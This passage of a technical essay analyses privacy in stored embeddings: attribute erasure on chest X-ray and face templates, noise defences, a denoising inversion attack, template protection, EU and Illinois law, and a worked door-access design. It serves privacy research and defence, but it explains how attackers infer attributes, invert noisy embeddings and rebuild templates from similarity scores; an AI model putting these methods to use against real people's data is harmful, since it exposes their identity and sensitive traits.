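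To separate the two, He and colleagues calculate an imputation ceiling, the highest AUROC that anyone can reach from the diagnosis alone. Let π₁ be the share of X-rays with a tube that also show a collapsed lung, and π₀ the share among X-rays without a tube. The association is β = π₁ − π₀, and the ceiling is

½ + |β| / 2.

The formula comes from comparing pairs of X-rays, one with a tube and one without. Ranking by diagnosis puts the X-ray with the tube higher if only that one shows a collapsed lung, which happens with probability π₁(1 − π₀). It puts the X-ray with the tube lower with probability (1 − π₁)π₀, and ties count half. The invented release in the first section had π₁ = 0.8 and π₀ = 0.05, so its ceiling is 0.875, which the attacker reached there by reading the diagnoses.

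He and colleagues used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts had marked the tubes. Of the 1,423 X-rays with a tube, 1,253 showed a collapsed lung, so π₁ is 0.8805. Of the 17,814 without a tube, 1,943 showed a collapsed lung, so π₀ is 0.1091. The association is 0.7714 and the ceiling is 0.886.

If an attack scores above the ceiling, the embeddings must be leaking something beyond the diagnosis. A score below the ceiling doesn't show whether they are, because the attack may be using the diagnosis badly while still detecting some tubes directly.

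The researchers fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained attackers on the erased embeddings of a second set and tested them on a third. They tried logistic regression and a neural network each time and kept whichever did better on validation data. For the conditional attack, they also gave the attacker the diagnosis, then measured how well it ranked patients within each diagnosis group. These are the AUROCs for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays:

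| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

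After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still rank patients within each diagnosis group by how likely they were to have tubes, with an AUROC of 0.771. A custodian who ran the two usual checks would have approved the release. The first check trains a linear probe for tubes on the data used to fit LEACE, and this probe always scores exactly 0.5. The second compares an attack with the imputation ceiling, and the attack scored 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886.

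That figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.744 to 0.797, but it depends heavily on a few images. Each test set had only 34 X-rays with a tube and no collapsed lung, and the weighting gives the group without a collapsed lung slightly more than half of the score. The conclusion also holds for two other encoders, where the conditional AUROC after LEACE was 0.671 and 0.648, and the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

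### Why both protections can't hold together

LEACE also seriously harmed performance on the permitted task. The linear probe's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and some of the remaining leakage has the same cause.

Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs averages 1 for patients who have one and 0 for patients who don't, whether or not they have a tube. The score then reveals nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis, at least on average. But 88% of patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, so their average score is 0.88, while the average for everyone else is 0.11. LEACE has to remove this gap. The simplest way is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77:

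| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Chest tube | 0.23 | −0.77 |
| No chest tube | 1 | 0 |

Patients with and without tubes now both average 0.11. But within each diagnosis, patients with tubes score 0.77 lower, so the score leaks tube status to anyone who knows the diagnosis. A patient with a collapsed lung and a tube also scores only 0.23 higher than a patient with neither, so the probe will often miss treated collapsed lungs.

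Before erasure, the linear probe on the real embeddings ranked an X-ray showing a collapsed lung with a tube above one showing neither about 95% of the time. After LEACE, that figure fell to 61%. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 89% to 81%.

If a linear score averages g₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and g₀ for those without one, regardless of tubes, then the average scores of patients with and without tubes differ by β(g₁ − g₀), where β is the difference in the rate of collapsed lung between those two groups. LEACE forces the difference in average scores to zero. When tubes and collapsed lungs are associated, β is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average. This association also limits a perfect nonlinear eraser. If it made the embeddings independent of tube status but kept any information about the diagnosis, they would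 still reveal tube status among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

Task-conditional LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, equalises the average embeddings of patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis. It leaves the overall averages different, since that difference only reflects what the diagnosis already reveals. The custodian needs tube and diagnosis labels to fit the transformation, but can then apply it to every embedding without knowing the patient's diagnosis.

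Task-conditional erasure raised the linear probe's score for collapsed lungs to 0.865, recovering about three quarters of what was lost with LEACE. Conditional leakage stayed almost the same, at 0.767. An auditor who ignored the diagnosis would have wrongly chosen LEACE, because an attack on the embeddings alone scored 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after task-conditional erasure.

The new method is better for the recipient than for the patient. An AUROC of 0.767 within diagnosis groups is still a serious leak, and the linear attacker did slightly better than after LEACE. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, which left the method only about 100 such X-rays for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When they fitted the method directly on the released embeddings, a linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups, compared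 with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

Task-conditional erasure is also worth using only when the task and the attribute are strongly associated. In the third of CelebA pairs with the strongest associations, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when the linear probe compared people who differed in the sensitive attribute. In the third with the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. The average gain over all 85 pairs wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

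An earlier defence for chest X-ray embeddings made the leak worse. It subtracts the average effect of the attribute from every embedding that has it. Much of the average difference between patients with and without tubes comes from collapsed lungs, so the subtraction pushes patients with tubes away from others with the same diagnosis. A neural network's conditional AUROC rose by between 0.066 and 0.142 compared with unaltered embeddings.

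### Face templates

A face template can't lose all information about gender and still identify people perfectly, because a template that reveals exactly who someone is also determines every fixed fact about that person. An attacker who already has a labelled template of the same person can match the two to learn the person's gender. Erasure can therefore protect only people the attacker hasn't labelled.

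TEMPER, the method that Öztürk and colleagues propose, learns to shorten templates in a way that removes one attribute:

1. It starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the training templates vary most.
2. It trains a linear classifier and a neural network to predict gender from the shortened templates.
3. It adjusts the shortening to make these classifiers as unsure as possible. The measure is entropy, which is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.33 for one of 90%.
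4. It penalises any change in the similarity between two photographs of the same person. Without this penalty, the method could succeed by giving everyone the same template.

The last three steps repeat throughout training. The method also trains the classifiers on shortened templates from earlier rounds, so that it can't move gender information into directions the classifiers no longer use. After training, the system only has to multiply each template by a matrix of weights, add a constant and rescale the result.

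The researchers compared TEMPER with ten earlier methods on templates from ArcFace. They measured leakage as the balanced accuracy of their strongest attacker, which they trained after fixing the erasure method. They set the matching threshold to accept one stranger in 1,000. The table gives the highest share of true matches that each method kept under each of two limits on gender leakage. Guessing would score 50% on this measure of leakage.

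| Method | How it works | Leakage at most 52.5% | Leakage at most 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | Learns a shorter template | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| FaRM | Trains a network to spread out the templates within each gender | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| PE-MIU | Shuffles blocks of the template | 64.7% | 87.9% |
| Multi-IVE | Drops the principal components that best predict gender | 15.7% | 68.8% |
| PCA alone | Keeps the leading components, without gender labels | 5.1% | 82.3% |

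Without erasure, the system accepted 97.6% of true matches, and gender leakage was 96.0%. Holding leakage to 52.5% with TEMPER raises the share of missed matches from 2.4% to 17.6%, which few operators would accept at a login screen. With a limit of 55%, the system still accepts 92.1% of true matches and misses 7.9%.

Shortening the embedding alone provides part of the protection. PCA with 42 numbers kept 92.0% of true matches, with gender leakage of 70.7%. TEMPER with 42 numbers and a light privacy setting kept 92.1%, with leakage of 54.5%, so its training removed much of the remaining gender information without losing more true matches.

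With ethnicity divided into four groups, TEMPER kept 79.6% of true matches with leakage of at most 27.5%, where guessing scores 25%. But when the researchers trained attackers on half of the people in the test collection and attacked the other half, every ethnicity setting they tried leaked more than 27.5%. The two best leaked 28.7% and 30.0%, and another rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. Of the two gender settings, one stayed within its limit and the other rose to 53.6%. An operator should therefore test with labelled faces that resemble its own users.

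The classifiers used in training can't be used for the audit either. In one variant of TEMPER, the training classifier identified gender correctly at most 51.8% of the time, while a new neural network did so at least 62.2% of the time on the same templates.

### Identity in general image encoders

Some companies that search for reused backgrounds or manipulated documents would instead prefer image embeddings that can't be used to recognise anyone. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *From Measurement to Mitigation* for CLIP, two versions of the image encoder DINO, and SSCD, an encoder for detecting copied images.

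LEACE needs to remove only one direction for a yes-or-no attribute, but identity has as many values as there are people. The researchers averaged each person's embeddings, subtracted the overall average, and found the 192 or 256 directions along which these averages varied most. They then removed those directions from every embedding. The table shows the percentage of true matches that a trained linear verifier accepted. The verifier had 16 labelled images per person available for training, and its threshold was meant to accept one stranger in 10,000.

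| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

These encoders recognised faces poorly even before removal. ArcFace, by comparison, accepted 94.0% on CelebA and 79.6% on VGGFace2. After removal, CLIP still accepted 13% on CelebA, more than a thousand times the roughly 0.01% expected by chance at this threshold. George and colleagues' description of the result as near chance is therefore too generous for CLIP on CelebA. The CelebA test also had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match exceeds the intended rate.

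After removal, three of the four encoders kept at least 93% of their original accuracy on ordinary image classification. SSCD, which wasn't designed for that task, kept 83% to 85%. A version of LEACE preserved about as much accuracy, but the study doesn't compare how well the two methods hide identity or test whether a classifier can still predict sex or ethnicity. Some of the removed directions probably carried information about sex and ethnicity, since these differ between people, but LEACE's results on faces are a good reason to check with a neural network whether either can still be predicted.

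### Noise aimed at a concept

A defender can add random noise to an embedding instead of removing directions from it. Differential privacy formalizes this by limiting how much more likely one input is than another to produce a given output. In the usual version for embeddings, the limit grows with the distance between the two inputs, so no output may be more than e^(ε·distance(x, y)) times as likely from embedding x as from embedding y. A smaller ε requires more noise.

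Ordinary methods add equal noise to every number in the embedding. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPARSE, which concentrates the noise on the numbers that carry a chosen concept. To find those numbers, SPARSE takes sentences that contain sensitive words and makes copies without those words. It then learns a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the embedding. The mask has to keep enough numbers for a classifier to tell the originals from the copies, and a penalty limits how many it keeps.

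SPARSE rescales the mask so that its values add up to the number of dimensions in the embedding, then scales the noise in each dimension by the square root of that dimension's value. With four dimensions and a mask of (1, 0, 0, 0), the rescaled values are (4, 0, 0, 0). The first dimension gets twice as much noise as it would if all dimensions were treated equally, and the others get almost none. The average squared length of the noise doesn't change.

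The researchers tested this on clinical notes using vec2text, the inversion method described earlier, retrained on the noisy embeddings. They measured leakage at ε = 10 as the percentage of sensitive words that appeared in the reconstructed text.

| Type of word | No noise | Equal noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88 | 43 | 28 |
| Symptom | 83 | 38 | 29 |
| Disease | 70 | 23 | 18 |
| Age | 58 | 32 | 29 |

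Equal noise accounts for most of the reduction, and aiming it helps most with sex. The 28% figure means that the reconstructions often left out the right word, not that an attacker would be wrong about most patients' sex. Even a coin toss would be right about half the time, and a probe trained to predict sex from the noisy embeddings might score much higher than 28%. Tsai and colleagues don't report such a probe for the clinical notes.

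Their results on everyday sentences suggest that such a probe would matter. Vec2text recovered 19% of the sensitive words at ε = 10, while a simple network trained to detect individual words found 30%. SPARSE lowered the score on a sentence-similarity test from 74 to 65, while equal noise lowered it to 61. With less noise, at ε = 20, the two defences leaked almost equally, at 37% and 38%. The study doesn't measure how useful the clinical embeddings remained.

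SPARSE's formal guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, because it protects nothing outside the mask. SPARSE measures distance differently for each number in the embedding, and it multiplies a difference by about 1,000 where the mask value is zero. Two texts that differ by 0.1 in one such number are therefore about 100 apart, so at ε = 10 one may be about e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the other to produce a given output.

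The published values of ε are also hard to interpret. At ε = 10, the formula for sampling the noise would give an embedding of 768 numbers noise with an average length of about 77, while the embedding's own length is around 1. That much noise would almost certainly make similarity scores useless, so the experiments probably used less than the formula implies.

### An attack trained to undo noise

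Noise can look more protective than it is if the attacker doesn't try to remove it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes DAEI, an attack that tries to remove the noise. It targets a service that adds Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to every number in an embedding before releasing it. The attacker never sees a clean embedding, but can send texts to the service and knows or can estimate the size of the noise.

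Noise of this size disrupts vec2text's correction loop. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the noise has a typical length of 0.28. The loop compares the stolen embedding with the embedding of its latest guess. Because both are noisy, even a perfect guess appears to be about 0.39 away, and the corrector then changes the text in response to noise.

DAEI first trains a network h to clean the embeddings. Normally that would require clean examples, but a result from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate makes it possible to do without them. For a noisy embedding y with n numbers and noise variance σ², the estimate is

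‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − nσ²,

where div h(y) measures how strongly each cleaned number responds to a change in its noisy version. On average, this equals the squared error against the clean embedding.

Suppose embeddings are single numbers that average 0, with a variance of 3 before noise is added, and the noise has a variance of 1. The attacker sees only the noisy values, whose variance is 4. If *h* multiplies each value by *a*, the estimate averages 4(1 − *a*)² + 2*a* − 1, which is lowest when *a* is 0.75. The same multiplier also brings the noisy values closest to the clean ones.

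DAEI then trains vec2text on cleaned embeddings, adjusts the cleaning network to produce better text, and cleans both embeddings in the correction loop. The researchers scored the results with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 1, how many short word sequences two texts share. On GTR-base embeddings, DAEI scored 0.49 and vec2text trained directly on noisy embeddings scored 0.19. Without noise, vec2text scored 0.63. On medical exam questions, which weren't in the training data, DAEI scored 0.49 and vec2text trained directly on noisy embeddings scored 0.17. DAEI still scored 0.40 when the noise was twice as large as in training.

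The texts are at most 32 tokens long, and the study doesn't measure how many sensitive words the attack recovered. Even so, the results show that this amount of equal Gaussian noise protects short texts poorly, although earlier work had found that it stopped vec2text with little loss of usefulness.

Wang and colleagues did not test DAEI on SPARSE. Its cleaning step would need changes, because SPARSE's noise has a different distribution and varies from number to number. That variation could also help an attacker, who might use the almost untouched numbers to estimate the noisy ones. Tsai and colleagues retrained their attackers on noisy embeddings, but none had a separate cleaning step. In the tests on Gaussian noise, adding a cleaning step more than doubled the BLEU score, so the leakage reported for SPARSE may be an underestimate.

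### Whether locating the attribute helps the defender

SPARSE uses a basic form of interpretability to find the numbers in an embedding that carry a concept, then suppresses them. The mask it learns is at least partly specific to the concept it protects. When SPARSE protected a single weekday, leakage of that word fell by 76%, compared with 46% for similar words and 12% for unrelated words.

The defence improves further when it identifies more accurately which numbers in an embedding reveal sensitive information. Tsai and colleagues built a version with full access to the attacker's model, which used integrated gradients, a standard interpretability method, to measure how much each number contributed to the attacker's prediction. On the everyday sentences at ε = 10, leakage was 12%, compared with 19% for ordinary SPARSE and 22% for equal noise, and the embeddings were slightly more useful.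 At ε = 20, the advantage in leakage shrank to a few percentage points. A real defender wouldn't have the attacker's model but could train a substitute.

Finding and dropping the sensitive numbers has worked less well for faces. Multi-IVE ranks principal components by how much they help predict gender and removes the highest-ranked ones. With 128 components left, its gender leakage was 75.2%, compared with 93.4% for the 128 leading components, so the ranking did identify gender information. But keeping only the 42 leading components leaked less, at 70.7%, and kept more true matches, 92.0% against 90.2%. Across most of the range that Öztürk and colleagues tested, shortening templates without looking for gender worked better than both Multi-IVE and its predecessor, IVE.

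Both methods still protect against neural networks far better than LEACE, which barely affects them. Combining LEACE with PCA doesn't help much either, since a neural network predicted gender from the combination within one percentage point of its accuracy on PCA alone. Tsai and colleagues compared SPARSE with other kinds of noise but not with LEACE.

None of these comparisons includes a sparse autoencoder. LEACE already makes the smallest change that a fixed linear rule can make to equalise the averages, so subtracting a feature's direction by such a rule can't achieve this with a smaller change. A different kind of edit, switching a feature off only where it is active, would leave most embeddings untouched and so might do less damage, but it would miss everything about the attribute that the feature doesn't capture. For example, switching off FaceMINT's feature for older men with beards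 would do nothing to hide the age of a clean-shaven man.

LEACE, TEMPER and SPARSE all need someone to name the attribute and supply labelled examples. A dictionary of features may therefore be more useful before erasure. A custodian could search it for attributes that nobody had thought to remove, such as the chest tubes, and then train an ordinary eraser for them.

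## Deciding whether and how to store embeddings

Erasing an attribute from face templates makes matching less accurate and is often incomplete. An operator can instead keep the attribute and limit who can read or use the embeddings. Whether that is enough depends on how much the service needs the embeddings and on what a thief or an insider would learn from them that they couldn't learn more easily elsewhere.

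### What the embeddings are worth and what they add to a theft

Document search needs stored embeddings because re-embedding the whole collection for every query would be far too slow, but a door lock can use badges instead of face templates.

The harm also depends on what else the operator stores. Protecting only the vectors achieves almost nothing if the original texts or photographs are stored with them. Face templates are a partial exception, because a thief can use them to quickly search other collections for the same people.

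If someone steals an employee's biometric template (the stored embedding used to recognise them), the company can cancel it and enrol the employee again, which stops the thief from using it to log in. But the old template can still reveal the employee's ethnicity ten years later, because ethnicity doesn't change.

### What each control stops

| Control | Attacker it stops | Attacker it doesn't stop | Cost |
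|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | A thief with a stolen disk or backup | An intruder or employee who uses the running system | Very little speed |
| Encryption during search | A host or intruder without the decryption key | Anyone who has the key | Much slower comparisons |
| Protected templates | Someone trying to rebuild the template, in tests so far | Possibly someone who only wants one attribute | More missed matches, slower enrolment |
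| Limits on exports and queries | Someone copying the whole store through a user's account | A thief with a few vectors and a public encoder | Delays for staff who need bulk data |
| Short retention | A thief who arrives after the deletion | Anyone who made a copy earlier | Enrolling some people again |

Export limits help most when the encoder is private, because vec2vec needs tens of thousands of stolen vectors before it can translate them. If the encoder is public, a probe works on even a single stolen template, so an export limit reduces the number of victims but not the accuracy of the attack. Operators also shouldn't count on attackers lacking training data, because *Uncovering Risks of Data-Free Feature Vector Inversion Attacks Against Vector Databases* (Qin, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes inversion attacks that generate their own.

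If a company has 400 employees, replaces a fifth of them every year and never deletes a template, after ten years it will hold the templates of 400 current employees and 800 former ones. Deleting each template when its owner leaves would cut the number of people exposed by two thirds, provided the company also deletes its backups.

### Comparing templates without decrypting them

Databases with encryption at rest normally decrypt vectors in memory to search them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a server add and multiply encrypted numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is a sum of products, so the server can compute it without decrypting either one. A separate machine with the key then decrypts only the score.

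Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, rejected this approach for a system that would identify recipients of humanitarian aid. The approach needed too much computing, and nobody could guarantee that the decryption key would be safe in an unstable region.

The scores can also reveal a template. The invented template (2, 1, 2) from the first section becomes (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) when scaled to length 1. Someone who can submit any vector and see the exact score could submit (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to get all three numbers. A template of 512 numbers would take 512 queries. The system should therefore return only "match" or "no match", and accept only templates that a trusted camera has just computed.

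### Protected templates

Websites store passwords as hashes, scrambled values that nobody can easily turn back into the password. This doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of the same person give slightly different templates, which an ordinary hash would turn into unrelated values. Template protection is an attempt to transform templates in a way that hides them but keeps similar ones similar.

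The standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets out what such a transformation should achieve. Nobody should be able to recover the original template (irreversibility) or tell that protected templates in two systems belong to the same person (unlinkability). The operator should be able to cancel a protected template and create a new one from the same face (renewability). The system must also still recognise people accurately.

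PolyProtect gives each person a secret key, which consists of five coefficients between −50 and 50 and the exponents 1 to 5 in random order. It turns five neighbouring numbers of the template into one:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅.

It then moves along the template and repeats the calculation. If neighbouring groups share three numbers, a template of 512 numbers becomes one of 255. A smaller version might use groups of two that share one number, with coefficients 3 and −2 and exponents 2 and 1. The template (2, 1, 2) then becomes (3×2² − 2×1, 3×1² − 2×2), or (10, −1). The template (−2, 1, 2) gives the same result, so even someone with the key can't be sure which was the original.

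An attacker doesn't need to recover the exact original template. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the key and runs a solver, which starts from a guess and adjusts it until the guess's protected version points in the same direction as the stolen protected template. With random keys, this nearly always produced a template that matched the victim. The researchers then changed the system to test each new key by attacking it, and to discard the key if the rebuilt template would match even at a threshold loose enough to accept one stranger in five.

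The table gives percentages for the encoder iResNet100, with groups that share three numbers and a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000.

| Photographs | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | Missed matches, unprotected | Missed matches, selected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | 98.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Phone cameras | 99.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Inside a car | 99.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

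Finding a good key for one person took about 30 minutes and 442 failed attempts on average. The protection is also only as good as the solver the system used to choose the keys. Earlier work on PolyProtect used a solver that minimised straight-line distance, and the researchers made inversion much more successful by minimising cosine distance instead. Another improvement to the solver could weaken the selected keys in the same way.

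An attacker with someone's key could also infer attributes without inverting the protected template. They could run labelled public photographs through the encoder and the same key, then train a probe on the results. If keys are chosen at random, the attacker might not need to know the key. In a template of 512 numbers scaled to length 1, a typical number is about 0.04 and its square is about 0.002, so the term with exponent 1 usually outweighs the other four. The protected template is then roughly every second number of the original, multiplied by a constant. In Morales and colleagues' study, a tenth of the numbers was enough to classify sex and ethnicity. The PolyProtect study measures inversion but not attribute inference, so an operator who wants to hide attributes should test the protected templates with a probe.

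### Storing sparse codes

Some operators might store only the list of features that a sparse autoencoder finds active, without their strengths, but keeping so little data may not be safer. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, the August 2026 study of activations sent between computers, supports this concern. The researchers kept the strongest 5% of an image network's 4,608 activations for each face and trained a decoder to draw the face from those. A face recogniser then picked the closest match among 211 people, using a different photograph of each.

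| What the decoder received | Right person picked |
|---|---|
| All activations | 38.4% |
| Strongest 5%, with positions and values | 24.9% |
| Their positions only | 24.5% |
| Their values in random positions | 1.1% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.5% |

The positions alone still picked the right person 20.8% of the time when the decoder had never seen anyone in the test.

These percentages don't apply to sparse autoencoders. The activations in the study form a grid that follows the layout of the photograph, so their positions roughly show the shape of the face. When the researchers shuffled blocks of positions, identification fell to 1.1%. The features of a face template have no such layout, so identifying people from them would require a different attack.

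A list of active features can reveal attributes, since SCOUT's selectivity scores are based only on which features are active. Such a list could also identify a person. Choosing 32 features from 8,192 allows about 2²⁹⁸ combinations, and 2³³ would be enough to give everyone alive a different one. The 2²⁹⁸ figure is an upper limit, because features tend to occur together. Still, an operator who encrypts the features' strengths but leaves the list readable, perhaps to make searching faster, may leave the more revealing part unprotected.

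An audit of such a system needs a trained attacker. When the researchers tried to reconstruct faces from positions by direct optimisation, without training photographs, the results scored 0.08 on a visual similarity measure where identical images score 1. The trained decoder's reconstructions scored 0.75.

### When EU law applies

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, including a face template filed under an employee's name. It defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. Article 9 forbids using biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Using face templates in a door lock therefore requires an exception. If a company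 embeds the same photographs only to find reused backgrounds, the embeddings may still be personal data, but Article 9's rule on biometric identification probably doesn't apply.

Article 9 also restricts data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU Court of Justice ruled that this includes data from which someone could infer these facts. Lithuania had published declarations of interests that named officials' spouses or partners, and a reader could infer a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name.

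By that reasoning, a template that reveals ethnicity to an ordinary classifier could be sensitive data whatever the operator's purpose. But the GDPR's preamble says that photographs shouldn't automatically count as sensitive data, although many show a person's apparent ethnicity. An operator who runs an ethnicity probe is clearly covered, but the judgment doesn't settle whether the same is true of an operator who only stores vectors that somebody could probe for ethnicity.

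Removing names may take embeddings outside data protection law for some holders but not for others. In case C-413/23 P (2025), an EU agency had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced the names with codes, and sent some of them to a consultancy that couldn't match the codes to names. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that such data aren't always personal data for the recipient, but that the organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects the data. The Court set aside the earlier judgment and sent the case back to the lower court (*Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The case was about the EU institutions' own data protection rules, but the GDPR uses the same definitions, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

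Under the ruling, whether X-ray embeddings without names are personal data depends on who receives them. A university with no scans and no patient records may be unable to identify anyone. A hospital that contributed some of the scans could run its own copies through the public encoder and look for identical vectors, so its patients' embeddings are personal data for that hospital. The embeddings also remain personal data for a custodian that can link them to names, and the custodian should tell patients about the recipients when it collects the scans.

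### Changes under discussion

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have treated data as sensitive only if they directly reveal a characteristic, which would have reversed the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that change before publication, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

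The published proposal also narrowed the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' governments, in their position of October 2026, keep the present definition and allow biometric verification with safeguards. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position, and Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reports in its December update *Digital Omnibus* that talks there have paused. For now, the existing GDPR applies.

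The exception for verification matters most to companies that store face templates. The Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026) limits the exception to one-to-one comparisons that confirm a claimed identity, with the biometric data or the means of verification under the person's sole control. The template could be stored on the person's device, or encrypted on the company's server if only the person holds the key. Under the draft, companies should also prefer methods without biometrics where possible.

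### Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry and any information based on them that a company uses to identify someone, however it is converted or stored. Converting a face scan into an embedding therefore does not exempt a company from the act. The company must publish a retention policy, give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects the data. It must destroy the data once the purpose of collecting it has been met, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

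People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan could count as a new violation. If 400 employees each scanned their faces four times a day for 230 days, that would be 368,000 violations, or $368 million at the negligent rate. An August 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method, which would reduce the total to $400,000. The act regulates identification and has no separate rule on inferring ethnicity or age from a template.

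### A worked decision: face templates for door access

Suppose a company with 400 employees in Dublin and Chicago wants to use face recognition at its doors, so that nobody can get in with a lost or borrowed badge. A badge with a PIN would be enough for most of the doors. The company decides that only its laboratories justify a face check, so it has to enrol 30 employees instead of 400.

A company with 400 employees could let people in without a badge by comparing each face with every stored template, but the chance of a false match grows with the number of comparisons. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000 per comparison, a system with all 400 templates would let a stranger in about 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰, or 3.9%, of the time. Even with 30 templates, the figure would be 0.3%. If people present a badge first, the system makes one comparison and the figure is 0.01%.

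Requiring a badge also removes the need for a central database. The company stores each template on the employee's badge and keeps no copy. At the door, the reader computes a new template from the camera image and sends it to the badge. The badge's chip compares the two templates and returns a signed "yes" or "no", so the stored template never leaves the badge.

If each person's template is stored only on a chip in their badge, a thief who breaks into the company's server finds no templates, and an administrator has none to export or probe. Someone who steals a badge would have to break into the chip to get one person's template. The company also locks each chip after enrolment so that a thief can't replace the template with their own, as happened in the attack on Windows Hello. Matching is as accurate as before because the template is unaltered. The main drawback is that anyone who loses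 a badge has to enrol again.

If the company wanted all 400 employees to enter without badges, it would need a much stricter threshold. Keeping a stranger's overall chance of being accepted at one in 10,000 would require a false match rate of about one in 4 million for each comparison. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues report missed matches only for false match rates down to one in 10,000, where PolyProtect with selected keys missed between 1.5% and 10.4% of matches on iResNet100 templates. The company therefore can't use their results to determine how often PolyProtect would lock out its own staff.

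The badge design seems to fit the sole-control condition in the May draft, but the draft isn't law yet, so in Dublin the company needs one of the existing exceptions. Consent is a weak exception between employer and employee because staff may feel unable to refuse, so the company offers a badge and PIN to anyone who prefers them. In Chicago it gives notice and collects written releases before enrolment, even though it won't keep the templates.

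The largest remaining risk is the reader, which handles every face that passes. An intruder who controlled it could copy the camera images and would not need stored templates. The company therefore has the reader delete each image and template as soon as the badge responds, and doesn't allow the supplier to collect them remotely.

The design does little to hide employees' attributes from the company itself, which still has their badge photographs. Anyone there with access to the photographs and a public encoder could compute new templates and run any probe on them. Only a rule against doing so and tight limits on who can open the photographs would reduce that risk.

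## Deciding what to publish about interpretability methods

An operator can limit who reads its embeddings, but the researchers who build interpretability tools decide whether to publish them. These researchers currently have little reason to keep their methods or code secret, because an attacker can usually learn as much with an ordinary probe. They have a stronger reason to withhold a finished dictionary with named features if it works on an encoder that attackers can't run themselves.

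### What each kind of release saves

Researchers who build a tool like SCOUT can publish the idea, the code, a dictionary they trained for one encoder, or that dictionary with names for its features.

| Release | Work it saves an attacker | Work it saves a defender |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Working out that sparse features can match personal attributes | Realising that embeddings may carry attributes nobody has checked for |
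| The code | Some programming | The same programming, and a way to check the published results |
| A trained dictionary for one encoder | Collecting inputs, running them through the encoder and training | The same, for every operator that uses this encoder |
| The dictionary with named features | Finding out what each feature means | Drawing up a list of attributes to test for and remove |

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out how to judge whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They argue that a publication matters most to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have produced it themselves. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

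Almost anyone can get the computing power to train a dictionary for face templates, since SCOUT's took about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. Downloading a published dictionary would mostly save an attacker from having to collect millions of photographs and work out what the features mean. The dictionary would also be easy to copy, since SCOUT's autoencoder has about 8.4 million weights, which fit in a file of roughly 34 MB.

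Feature names alone are nearly useless to an attacker. A label like "Feature 4,012: bald" doesn't specify the feature's direction in the embedding space, and a retrained dictionary would probably have different features in a different order. But operators can still use a list of names to learn what their templates contain.

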